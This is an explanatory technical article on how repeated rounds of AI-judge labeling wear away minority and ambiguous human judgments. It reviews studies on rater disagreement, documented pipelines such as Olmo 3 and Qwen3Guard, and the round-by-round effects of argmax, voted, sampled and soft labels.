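# How Repeated AI Labeling Erodes Minority and Ambiguous Judgments

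## Disputed labels and the loop of AI labelers

In AI labeling, developers use a language model instead of a human rater to label the data they train other models on. This model is called an AI labeler or a judge. In the later stages of training, it mostly supplies preference labels, which mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and safety labels, which record whether a prompt or response is acceptable, usually as "safe" or "unsafe".

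Developers can use preference labels either to train a reward model, which scores responses to guide a chatbot's training, or to train the chatbot without a reward model through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. They mostly use safety labels to train guard models, the classifiers that screen what users send to a chatbot and what it sends back.

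Researchers first used language models as judges to grade finished systems cheaply. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, describes how the role has since expanded to building datasets and improving models during training. This makes possible a loop in which a judge labels data, developers train a new model on the labels, and the new model becomes the next judge. Each pass through the loop is a relabeling round, or generation. When a question has one right answer, the loop may do little harm and can even correct mistakes. Its effect is less obvious when competent people give different answers.

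### Why raters disagree

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them makes a mistake, such as misreading the prompt, missing a false statement in a long answer or clicking the wrong button late in a shift. Annotation projects have traditionally treated most disagreement as error, so they ask several people, keep the majority's answer as the pooled label and discard the rest.

Labelers also disagree when the item or the instructions are ambiguous. In one prompt from the preference dataset HelpSteer2, a user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes such a server in the first person, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are fair readings of the request. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text, which found that guidelines were vague and criteria often undefined,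 so annotators each worked out their own version of the task.

Raters also disagree because their values differ, and "values" here includes everything from moral commitments to a preference for short answers. Two raters can understand a question about physically disciplining a pet in the same way and still disagree about whether a chatbot should answer it. Institutions differ in this way too. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. When the team counted controversial prompts as unsafe, the largest version scored 91.4 on Aegis, a safety benchmark with strict labels, and 68.8 on OpenAI's more permissive moderation benchmark. (The score is F1, which combines false alarms and misses, with 100 as the maximum.) When the team counted the same prompts as safe, the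 same model's score fell to 76.0 on Aegis and rose to 81.3 on OpenAI's benchmark.

A recent taxonomy, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), divides the field differently, into data, task and annotator factors, and groups errors and personal preferences together under annotator factors. It also separates systematic variation from random variation, since a model can learn only the systematic part. This scheme suits someone building a model of raters, but someone deciding which judgments are worth keeping needs errors and preferences in separate categories.

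Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often annotators disagree in two preference datasets, using individual votes that had previously been public only in pooled form. MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs with four annotators each; HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. By that count, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators *significantly* preferred opposite responses on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

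The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes, often several to a pair. Verbosity was the most common, cited in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32%, an underspecified task in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently, in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotator error. However, they inferred the causes from the text of the pairs without asking the raters, and they agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect). Still, errors would have to be several times more common than they found for the traditional assumption to hold. Much of what a pooled preference label discards is mundane, such as a rater's liking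 for shorter answers, but pooling treats disputes over refusals and safety the same way.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) named such variation and set out a program for keeping it. Computational linguists had been documenting irreconcilable annotations for well over a decade, under terms such as hard cases, contested labels and inherent disagreement. Plank proposed "human label variation" for all plausible variation in annotation, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. The word "variation" matters because "disagreement" suggests that the labels cannot all be right, whereas two labels for an ambiguous sentence may both be right. Plank divided existing methods into those that resolve variation, by majority vote or by filtering out low-agreement items, and those that embrace it, by training on the separate votes or on their distribution. The paper argued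 for the second approach in data, modeling and evaluation, and asked dataset builders to release each annotator's labels.

Plank also noted that nobody has a general method for separating the errors in a set of votes from the signal. Only part of the disagreement counts as information, and a later section deals with how to tell error from opinion.

### One relabeling round

In a relabeling round, the following happens in order.

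1. The judge receives an item, say a prompt with two responses A and B, along with instructions. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, for instance 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B.
2. The pipeline turns those probabilities into a stored label. An argmax label, also called a hard label, keeps only the most probable answer, here A. A sampled label is a random draw, which comes out as A six times in ten. A soft label keeps both numbers. Some pipelines poll several judges, or one judge several times, and store the winner.
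3. Developers filter the labeled items. They may drop pairs that are too close in quality, or too different in length, or on which the judge contradicted itself.
4. They train a new model on what remains.
5. The new model takes over as judge, for the same items or for fresh ones.

Here *p* is the way human raters split on an item, and *q*ₜ is the judge's probabilities in round *t*. Each round turns *q*ₜ into *q*ₜ₊₁. Human raters may have shaped *q*₁ through the first judge's training data, but none of the five steps uses *p*. Unless somebody adds new human labels, nothing in the loop pulls *q* back toward *p* once they diverge.

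A judge's 0.6 may mean that 60% of people would choose A, or it may express the model's confidence about a question that its instructions treat as having a single answer. Step 1 produces the same number in either case, so the two meanings can't be distinguished in later steps.

### Two documented pipelines

Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has one of the best-documented recipes. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes about 260,000 preference pairs for the Instruct version, which is meant for everyday chat. According to the breakdown in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of these, picking the chosen and rejected responses from the output of 23 open models of varying ability. For another 125,000, the developers used no judge and took the chosen response from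 a large model (Qwen3 32B) and the rejected one from a small model in the same family (Qwen3 0.6B), assuming that the larger model writes better. The remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations.

With a newer judge and stronger models writing the responses, the judged half of the pairs at first gave no improvement over the previous generation's data. The developers suspected that the two responses in each pair had become too similar in quality, so they made sure that weak models always contributed to the pool and stored the worst response as the rejected one. Because AI judges tend to score longer answers higher, they also limited the length gap in chat pairs to 100 tokens (word fragments). Each resulting training example contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, but no record of how narrowly the chosen response won.

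The final stage, reinforcement learning, uses a second judge. The model writes responses, and training reinforces the ones that score well. For general chat, Qwen3 32B gives each response a single score between 0 and 1. The published judge prompt calls for a short explanation and one score, and includes the instruction to be "as objective as possible". For the Instruct model, 18,761 of the prompts in this stage come from WildChat-4.8M, a collection of real chatbot conversations that includes ambiguous requests and political debates. So at least some of the items that receive a single, objective-sounding score are the kind people disagree about.

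Olmo 3 documents the judge, the stored label, the selection and the training. It does not document the return, since Olmo does not go on to label its own successor's data. (It is also the family in which Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked output diversity stage by stage, a matter for a later section.)

Qwen3Guard comes closer to a closed loop. Its developers assembled more than 1.19 million prompts and responses, some with human annotations. Several Qwen models labeled the rest for safety by vote, and the resulting labels had an F1 score above 0.9 against a human-labeled validation set. The developers then split the data in half. On each half they trained a strict classifier and a loose one, by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, and used the pair to relabel the other half. They marked an item "controversial" when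 the two classifiers disagreed. To correct remaining errors, they repeated the cross-labeling with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The finished guard then supplied the reward for training another Qwen model, Qwen3-4B.

This design is unusual because it deliberately keeps a category for disputed items. But the category records disagreement between two classifiers with deliberately shifted thresholds, so it captures items near the models' decision boundary, which may not be the items people disagree about. The category is also not fully preserved in the next step, when the guard's labels are used to reward a model in training. In the simpler of the team's two reward schemes, a response earned 1 if the guard called it safe and 0 otherwise, so "controversial" and "unsafe" counted the same. Without its reasoning mode, the model trained on that reward went from refusing 12.9% of requests to refusing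 96.6%. The other scheme, which also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals, avoided this increase.

Other papers describe shorter versions of the loop. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that judged open-ended answers for its own alignment training, with a vote over repeated judgments. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) summarizes Self-Taught Evaluator as a judge that repeatedly trains on its own verdicts, keeping only those that match the label its designers intended. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B labeled the entire training set for a group of smaller models. The developers chose it because its macro-F1 (the average of its scores across categories) was the highest of the candidates, at 0.517 out of 1.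 They kept it away from the test set because otherwise the smaller models' scores would have measured only their agreement with it.

These projects show that developers commonly use the parts of the loop and, in a few cases, join them end to end. None of the projects was designed to measure what happened to minority judgments.

### Measuring the spread

The label distribution, the share of raters who give each possible label to an item, can be used to track how much of a minority judgment is left after several rounds. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines it for yes-or-no labels as the number of annotators who say yes divided by the number who answered. If 60 of 100 raters prefer response A, the distribution is (0.6, 0.4). The label with the largest share, here A, is the modal answer. The same notation works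 for a judge, with probabilities in place of shares.

Label entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible labels. Unanimity gives 0 bits and an even two-way split gives 1. For the 60–40 item,

H = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.442 + 0.529 ≈ 0.97 bits,

so a 60–40 split is, by this measure, almost as open as a coin toss. A 95–5 split comes to 0.070 + 0.216 ≈ 0.29 bits.

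Entropy has a blind spot, because it ignores which label is on top. A judge that puts 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B has the same entropy as the raters above while reversing their verdict. Total variation distance catches this. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p − q|

For the reversed judge, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. For a judge that favors A too heavily, at (0.9, 0.1), it is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30 of every 100 raters would have to change their answer to match the judge. With two labels, the formula reduces to the difference between the raters' and the judge's shares of A, which Ni and colleagues average over a dataset.

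The rest of this discussion uses an example of 100 comparisons, with A as the more popular response in each. Human raters split 95 to 5 on 80 of them and 60 to 40 on the other 20, which are the disputed items. The last column gives the distance between the human split and a judge that assigns A a probability of 100%.

| Comparisons | Human split | Entropy (bits) | Distance to a certain "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
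| 80 | 95 to 5 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 60 to 40 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Mean of all 100 | | 0.42 | 0.12 |

The figures are invented but fairly close to those in real datasets. If four raters drawn at random labeled each item, about 19% of the first group and 84% of the second would show at least one dissenting vote, or 32% overall. That falls between the 24% and 39% that Zhang and colleagues counted, though they define divergence somewhat differently. Nearly half of those splits would come from the 95–5 items, so a handful of votes is a poor way to tell which items people really dispute.

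With 100 raters per comparison, there are 10,000 judgments, and 1,200 of them go against the majority: 400 on the lopsided items and 800 on the disputed ones. A human majority vote would remove all 1,200 from the pooled labels, but only once, and if someone has kept the individual votes, a later team can go back to them, as Zhang and colleagues did. When an AI judge supplies the labels, there may be no individual votes, and the next judge learns from the previous one's labels. The question is how much of the minority view, 5 votes in 100 on a lopsided item and 40 in 100 on a disputed one, remains after several such rounds.

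## Whether AI judges reproduce the spread of human opinion

A minority judgment can disappear before anyone stores a label. If 60 of 100 raters prefer response A and the judge puts 95% of its probability on A, even a soft label records only 5% dissent, compared with 40% among the raters. Researchers have compared judges' distributions with those of human raters fairly often on survey questions and text annotation, but much less often on pairs of chatbot responses. Their results vary a good deal, partly because they use different methods to get the distribution from the model.

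### Three ways to read a distribution

Token probabilities are the most direct way to get a distribution from a language model. Before generating each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt ends where the answer letter belongs, rescaling the probabilities of "A" and "B" to add up to 1 gives a distribution over the two answers.

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question ten or forty times and counting the answers. The counts depend on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature 1, if the model answers without reasoning first, the counts are a noisy estimate of its token probabilities. At temperature 0, the model picks its most probable token every time, so the answers barely vary. A model that reasons before answering may reason differently on each run, and the counts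 then also reflect those differences.

The third method is to describe a group of people in the prompt and ask the model to predict what percentage would choose each answer, say 60% for A and 40% for B. The 60% is the model's estimate of the share of people who would choose A, not its own confidence in A. The first two methods instead ask the model for a verdict and record how consistently it gives the same one.

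For models with the usual chatbot training, stated percentages match the split among human annotators much better than sampling does. Ni and colleagues compared the two methods in 120 matched settings, sampling ten answers per item. Stated percentages came closer to the annotators' split in 92.5% of the settings on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% on items with high disagreement. Sampling was better at identifying the majority label, with stated percentages doing better in only 28.3% of the comparisons.

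*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the spread of human and model answers using normalized entropy, which divides label entropy by its maximum for the number of options, so 1 means an even split however many options a question has. Across six models and three opinion datasets, human answers averaged 0.75. The models' stated percentages averaged 0.85, which is slightly too even, and their token probabilities averaged 0.32, which is far too concentrated. GPT-4.1 had the widest gap between token probabilities and human answers, at 0.67, because it put nearly all the probability on one option.

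When three models answered World Values Survey questions as people from a given country, the option with the highest stated percentage also differed from the most probable answer 37% of the time. Neither the stated percentages nor the answer probabilities were clearly better at identifying the humans' top answer, so the advantage of the stated percentages comes from how they are spread across the options. An even spread can match human answers by coincidence. One model's stated percentages fit Mongolia's answers better than those of all but one of the survey's 66 countries and regions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Mongolian answers being almost evenly spread.

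This distinction matters for labeling because a judge asked which of two responses is better returns a single verdict, drawn from the concentrated distribution. A model may correctly state a 60–40 split when asked for percentages and still choose the same response every time it is asked for a verdict. The pipelines described earlier collect a verdict, a category or a score. Results based on stated percentages therefore show what a judge could supply if developers asked for it, which is usually more than they store.

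### SimBench

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these tests. It converted 20 datasets, including national surveys, choices between gambles, moral dilemmas and joke ratings, to a single multiple-choice format. Two of the datasets are close to a judge's work. In ChaosNLI, 100 people labeled the relationship between each pair of sentences, and in DICES, a diverse pool of raters assessed the safety of chatbot conversations. *SIMBENCH* tested 45 models on more than 13,000 cases, some about a whole population and some about a group such as people aged 30 to 49.

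The score compares the model's distance from the human distribution with that of an uninformed guess:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(p, q) / TV(p, u))

Here *p* is the human distribution, *q* is the model's, and *u* is a uniform distribution, which gives every option an equal share. The researchers average the denominator over a dataset because the ratio is undefined when people split evenly. A perfect match scores 100. A model that does only as well as *u* scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

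The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Its average total variation distance was 0.19, meaning that about 19 of every 100 respondents would have had to change their answer to match its predictions. The uniform guess averaged 0.35. GPT-4.1, which also judged much of Olmo 3's preference data, scored 34.55. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Scores were highest on ordinary survey questions. On joke ratings and questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, even the best models often did worse than the uniform guess. Hu and colleagues suspect that alignment training suppresses the attitudes it targets, even when the model only has to predict other people's attitudes.

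Their most relevant result for relabeling concerns instruction tuning, which trains a base model that has only learned to predict text to follow requests. They compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and grouped the questions by how much people disagreed. On questions with near-consensus, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as human entropy rose (r = −0.942), and above a normalized entropy of about 0.8, tuning lowered the score. On a two-option question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. In the running example, the 95–5 comparisons, at 0.29, are well within the range where tuning raises the score, while the 60–40 comparisons, at 0.97, are in the range where it lowers the score.

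The correlation is so high partly because it is calculated from group averages; results for individual questions vary widely. The comparison is also flawed because the researchers chose the method that suited each type of model, using token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones. When they measured tuned models by token probabilities, every model they tried did worse, and many scored far below zero. A tuned judge's actual verdicts therefore probably fit disputed questions worse than the published curve suggests.

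Base models may deserve less credit than they get for matching human disagreement. A flat distribution is close to the human one whenever people are evenly divided, whatever the question. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.21 overall, barely distinguishable from equal shares. Such a model appears to preserve disagreement mainly because its output contains little information about which answer people favor.

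### Mass-covering and mode-seeking objectives

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the objectives of the two training stages. Both can be written as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, but with the distributions in opposite order. Pretraining minimizes

D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

where *p* is the distribution in the data and *q* the model's. The penalty is large wherever the data has an answer and the model gives it almost no probability, so the model learns to cover everything people write. This is a mass-covering objective. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model minimizes D(q‖σ), where σ is a target distribution that favors highly rewarded answers. The sum now weights each term by the model's own probabilities, so an answer the model never gives adds nothing to it. That makes the objective mode-seeking: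 the model can concentrate on one well-rewarded answer at little cost.

With the 60–40 item as the target for both penalties, a model that always answers A has an infinite mass-covering penalty, because it gives zero probability to an answer that 40% of people choose. Its mode-seeking penalty is log₂(1/0.6), or 0.74 bits.

This explains why a mode-seeking model incurs little penalty for dropping the minority, but not what would cause it to do so. With two options, a model can match a 60–40 split exactly, which makes both penalties zero. The minority disappears only if something prevents an exact match or if the target is already lopsided. In preference training, the target is lopsided because the reward shifts it toward the preferred answer. The size of the shift depends on the training method, which a later section covers.

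Hu and colleagues separated the good and bad effects of tuning with a mediation analysis, which uses a pair of regressions to split an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, here the entropy of the model's predictions, and the part that does not. Tuning lowered normalized entropy by 0.11 on average, and each unit of entropy was associated with a score about 15.6 points higher, so the indirect effect was −1.74 points. The direct effect, which the researchers attribute to better instruction following, was +6.46 points, so tuning raised the score by 4.72 points overall. The mixed readings also affect these estimates. Stated percentages are much flatter than a tuned model's verdicts, so 0.11 probably understates the narrowing in a labeling pipeline.

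Results are mixed for OLMo 2, an open model family that SimBench covers at several stages of training. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 15.90 as a base model, 11.28 after supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers) and 19.80 after DPO, a form of preference training. The 13-billion version went from 13.83 to −20.54 and then to 9.42. Both stages lowered the 7-billion version's score. Preference training thus improved the overall fit relative to the fine-tuned model in two of three cases, and the drop after fine-tuning coincides with the switch from token probabilities to stated percentages. These scores combine all questions, so the fit could still have worsened on disputed ones.

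### Predicting which items people dispute

Ni and colleagues' study is the closest of these to preference labeling because its annotation data include the HelpSteer2 preference votes. Its other datasets cover hate speech and three questions about emotions in Reddit comments. Ni and colleagues tested 60 setups, which combined five model sizes (8 to 671 billion parameters), three reasoning conditions, prompts with or without worked examples, and label distributions that were either stated by the model as percentages or estimated by sampling its answers.

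One of the three reasoning conditions used models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Some models in this family are rewarded during training for correct final answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code, and others are trained to reason in the same style. The other two conditions used ordinary chat models, which either answered immediately or were prompted to write out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting).

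Variance correlation and distributional alignment measure different abilities. For a yes-or-no label, the variance of the annotators' answers is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for a 60–40 split and about 0.05 for 95–5. Variance correlation is the correlation, across a dataset, between this variance and the variance computed from the model's predictions. It is high when the model spreads its predictions more on the items that people dispute. Like entropy, it ignores which label has the majority, and it also misses when the model's variance is too low by the same amount on every item. Distributional alignment, another name for average total variation distance, detects both errors, and lower values are better.

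On HelpSteer2, variance correlation was weak in every setting. Ordinary models with chain-of-thought did best, averaging 0.18 without worked examples, and the best of them reached 0.23. A judge at that level does little to help find the pairs that need more human votes.

For distributional alignment, the researchers assembled a high-variance subset in which at least two annotators dissented and the minority's share was between a third and a half. The reasoning-trained models did better in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons, but chain-of-thought improved the ordinary models in 70%. On the HelpSteer2 pairs without worked examples, the average distance (lower is better) was 0.272 for ordinary models answering at once, 0.202 for ordinary models using chain-of-thought, and 0.240 for the reasoning-trained models. Reasoning-trained models therefore sometimes did better than ordinary models that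 answered at once, but usually did worse than ordinary models that used chain-of-thought.

All three numbers are worse than a constant guess would achieve. Each of these most disputed items has a minority share of at least a third, so predicting a 50–50 split every time would never be off by more than 0.167. The models' average distance exceeded that for every dataset and every reasoning condition, even though they had instructions to consider possible disagreement.

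To find out why the reasoning-trained models did worse, Ni and colleagues read 40 hate-speech and emotion items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, had diverged. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning concentrated on the annotation guideline and assumed that everyone would apply it in the same way, while V3's considered people with different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may carry over to questions that have several. Forty items are too few to establish this, but other results are consistent with it. Forcing the reasoning-trained models to think longer, by replacing their end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait", rarely improved their results significantly. Yet they beat the ordinary models in 62.5% of comparisons when the task was to name the most likely human label, with repeated sampling. Larger models also improved more reliably at predicting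 the majority label than at predicting the split on high-variance items. The abilities that make models attractive as judges seem to develop faster than the ability to predict disagreement, which they would need to preserve minority judgments.

### Results from newer models

The models in SimBench and in Ni and colleagues' tests date from early 2025 or earlier. There is some reason to expect newer models to do better, because SimBench scores rose with model size and, among eight models, correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Studies from 2026 tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though not the strongest models of late 2026, and their results are mixed.

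Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report the most favorable results in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to the U.S. General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, about 100 per question, and asked for either a single answer or a probability for each option. They then compared the pooled results with the real population using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. On the American questions, the divergence was 0.011 to 0.023 with probabilities, close to a perfect match, and 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers. The gap was wider on the World Values Survey, where the divergence was 0.037 to 0.046 with probabilities for the three models that usually followed the format, and 0.23 to 0.38 with single answers. The fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, returned unusable output 85% of the time when asked for probabilities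 on that survey.

Recent models can evidently describe a population's opinions quite well when asked for a distribution. The single-answer results are more like a judge's verdicts, but each prompt included a different person's profile, which a labeling judge normally doesn't get. These profiles add variety to the pooled answers.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used data from a 2010 Korean shopping experiment that had never been public, so the data are unlikely to have been in the models' training sets. Fifty-two people, all in their twenties, considered 12 promotions for instant noodles and said whether they would buy, which brand, and how many packs. Ten models, again given individual profiles, answered the same questions. The paper compared the quantities using Wasserstein distance, the average number of packs by which answers would have to shift to turn one distribution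 into the other. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was off by 1.47 packs, and GPT-5.2 by 1.97. A baseline that ignored the promotions and always predicted the pooled human distribution was off by 0.64.

The study's main conclusion is that a model can match the average human response and still miss the distribution. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the smaller models, comes closest to illustrating this, with an average error of 0.73 packs in the mean and a Wasserstein distance of 1.81. But the pooled human data predicted the means better than any model did, with an error of 0.58, so "matching the average" overstates the models' accuracy. On brand choice, several models did beat the pooled data, perhaps because the prompts listed each respondent's existing brand preferences.

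The loss is clearest in the simplest of the three questions, where about 95% of the human answers were to buy something. Four of the ten models bought every time, so they never gave the minority answer, even though their purchase rate was off by less than five percentage points.

Moon and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering made the distributions worse, especially when the prompt prescribed the steps. This seems to contradict Ni and colleagues, who found that chain-of-thought helped. The likely explanation is that the models had to give different kinds of answers. A model that states percentages can use its reasoning to go through the views people might hold, while a model that has to answer as one shopper uses it to build a case for one purchase, and repeated runs tend to build the same case. Like the shopper model, a judge explaining which response is better has to argue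 for a single answer. SimBench only partly fits this explanation, because it used stated percentages and found almost no effect. Chain-of-thought lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.55 to 33.11 and raised DeepSeek-V3's from 32.89 to 33.16.

Repeated sampling gives a similar result for emotion labels. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each label 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times, using 28 possible emotion labels. Variation in the models' answers only weakly tracked disagreement among people, with a correlation between human and model entropy of 0.20 to 0.24. A much smaller model trained on the same kind of human labels reached 0.47. Each comment had only three to five human annotators, so human entropy is a rough estimate. This limits how high the correlations could go, but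 the limit is the same for all the models.

Raising the temperature brought the distributions somewhat closer to the human ones overall. For GPT-5.4-mini, though, the entropy correlation barely changed, from 0.216 at temperature 0 to 0.209 at temperature 1, so the extra randomness was not concentrated on the disputed comments. Developers who sample a judge at a higher temperature to recover minority judgments would get more dissent, but not necessarily on the comments that people disagree about.

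Switching judges changes the distribution too. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models to state travel, restaurant and shopping preferences as probabilities. Each model was fairly consistent from run to run. On a choice among 300 airports, however, Llama models of different sizes diverged from one another by 0.36 to 0.50 on the Jensen–Shannon scale. Changing the traveler or the context shifted each Llama model's answers less, by 0.13 to 0.33. The study has no human data, so it can't show which model was closer to people. In the relabeling loop, a new judge may therefore add different preferences to whatever it learned from the old judge's labels.

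### Whose judgments the errors affect

The errors may fall mostly on particular groups of people, rather than on anyone who happens to be in the minority. In SimBench, scores dropped when the prompt named a specific group instead of the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious people are (9.9 points), followed by political affiliation or ideology (5.0) and religious denomination (4.8). For gender and age, it was under 2 points. Hu and colleagues picked questions on which groups differ most, so they treat these figures as an upper bound.

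Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerate what is distinctive about a group rather than blurring it into the average, a distinction that a lower score doesn't capture. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' answers about their confidence in banks, but explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Sonnet 4.6 overstated such links more than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Asking a judge to answer as a conservative, then as a liberal, and so on, would therefore restore some spread to the labels, but it would exaggerate the differences between groups and greatly understate the disagreement within them.

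When models label without personas, their rates of agreement with different demographic groups seem to differ little. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) had three models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash) label texts for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, and checked how often each agreed with individual annotators. The estimated probability of agreement with any one demographic group stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but less on one of the toxicity datasets. By far the strongest predictor of agreement was how much the annotators disagreed among themselves. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern.

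That is reassuring about gender, race and education, each of which they reduced to two categories. They did not look at religion or politics, where SimBench found the largest drops. A judge can also agree equally often with every group and still lose every minority judgment. Suppose that men and women both split 60–40 on each of the 20 disputed comparisons in the running example. A judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with 60% of the men and 60% of the women. A demographic audit therefore finds no gap, even though all 800 dissenting judgments on those items are missing from the labels.

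## Argmax, sampled and soft labels over several rounds

Most AI judges fail to match the human split even before anyone stores a label. But suppose a judge matches it exactly, giving response A a probability of 0.6 on an item where raters split 60–40. How long the minority's 40% lasts then depends on how developers store the judge's answer.

### A 60–40 item, round by round

To isolate the effect of how labels are stored, we assume that the item belongs to a large group of comparisons that have the same split and that the models treat alike. We also assume that each new model learns the average of the group's stored labels exactly. If *s* is the judge's probability of A, then for each way of storing labels, *s* in the next round depends only on *s* in the current round. The table gives *s* as a percentage.

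| Stored label | First judge | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Majority of five sampled votes | 60 | 68 | 81 | 95 |
| One sample at temperature 0.5 | 60 | 69 | 84 | 96 |
| One sample at temperature 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Soft label | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The argmax map sends every value above ½ to 1 and every value below ½ to 0. Every stored label in the group is A, so the next model learns to assign A a probability of 1, and the minority judgment is lost after one round.

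Voting takes a little longer. The judge answers five times and the pipeline stores whichever answer comes up at least three times, so the map is the chance of three or more A's in five draws:

f(s) = 10s³(1 − s)² + 5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵

At s = 0.6 the terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683. Applying the formula again gives 0.813, and the next round gives 0.952. With three votes instead of five, the sequence is 0.60, 0.65, 0.72, 0.80. Developers add votes to make labels more reliable, but every extra pair of votes also brings the map closer to argmax.

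Sampling at a temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, this squares the odds each round, so odds of 1.5 (60 to 40) for A become 2.25, 5.06 and 25.6 over three rounds. Milder sharpening also pushes the share for A toward 100%, but more slowly. At T = 0.9, it reaches 76% after ten rounds and 97% after twenty.

A fixed point is a value that a map leaves unchanged. Voting and sharpening both have fixed points at 0, ½ and 1, and so does argmax if a coin toss settles ties. The one at ½ is unstable because, close to an even split, a five-vote round multiplies the distance from ½ by 1.875, and sampling at T = 0.5 doubles it. After enough rounds, a 51–49 item and a 95–5 item therefore have the same label. The final label depends only on which side of ½ the first judge was on. A judge that starts at 0.49 for A ends up always choosing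 B, even if most raters prefer A.

Temperatures above 1 make ½ the stable point instead. At T = 2, a 95–5 item becomes 81–19 after one round, 68–32 after two and 59–41 after three, so the labels show a near-even split that did not exist among the raters.

In the running example, suppose the judge starts from the human split on every item. One round of five-vote labels leaves the equivalent of about 9 of the 400 dissenting judgments on the lopsided items and 635 of the 800 on the disputed ones. After three rounds, about 97 of the original 1,200 are left, all on disputed items. The small minorities nearly disappear in the first round, and the 40% minorities do so two or three rounds later.

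### Drift under sampled labels

A single sample at temperature 1 is A with probability *s*, so the expected share of A stays at *s*, whatever *s* is. Sampling therefore preserves the split between labels in a large group of similar items, but it does not protect an item that resembles few others, because the next model has only that item's own labels to learn from.

Suppose the judge draws *N* labels for such an item and the next model learns their proportions exactly, without pooling across items. The new share, s′, has mean *s* and variance s(1 − s)/N. The chance that two randomly drawn labels differ, D = 2s(1 − s), measures how much spread is left. For a 60–40 split it is 0.48, and after one round its expected value is

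E[D′] = 2(E[s′] − E[s′²]) = 2(s − s² − s(1 − s)/N) = (1 − 1/N) D.

With five labels per item, D falls on average to 0.25 after three rounds and to 0.05 after ten. With 100 labels, it is still 0.43 after ten rounds. With one label, it drops to zero immediately, because disagreement requires at least two labels.

Biologists know this process as the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before. *Population genetics* (2024) explains that one variant eventually takes over the whole population, even without selection. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) interprets the loss of diversity in language models trained on their own text as the same kind of takeover.

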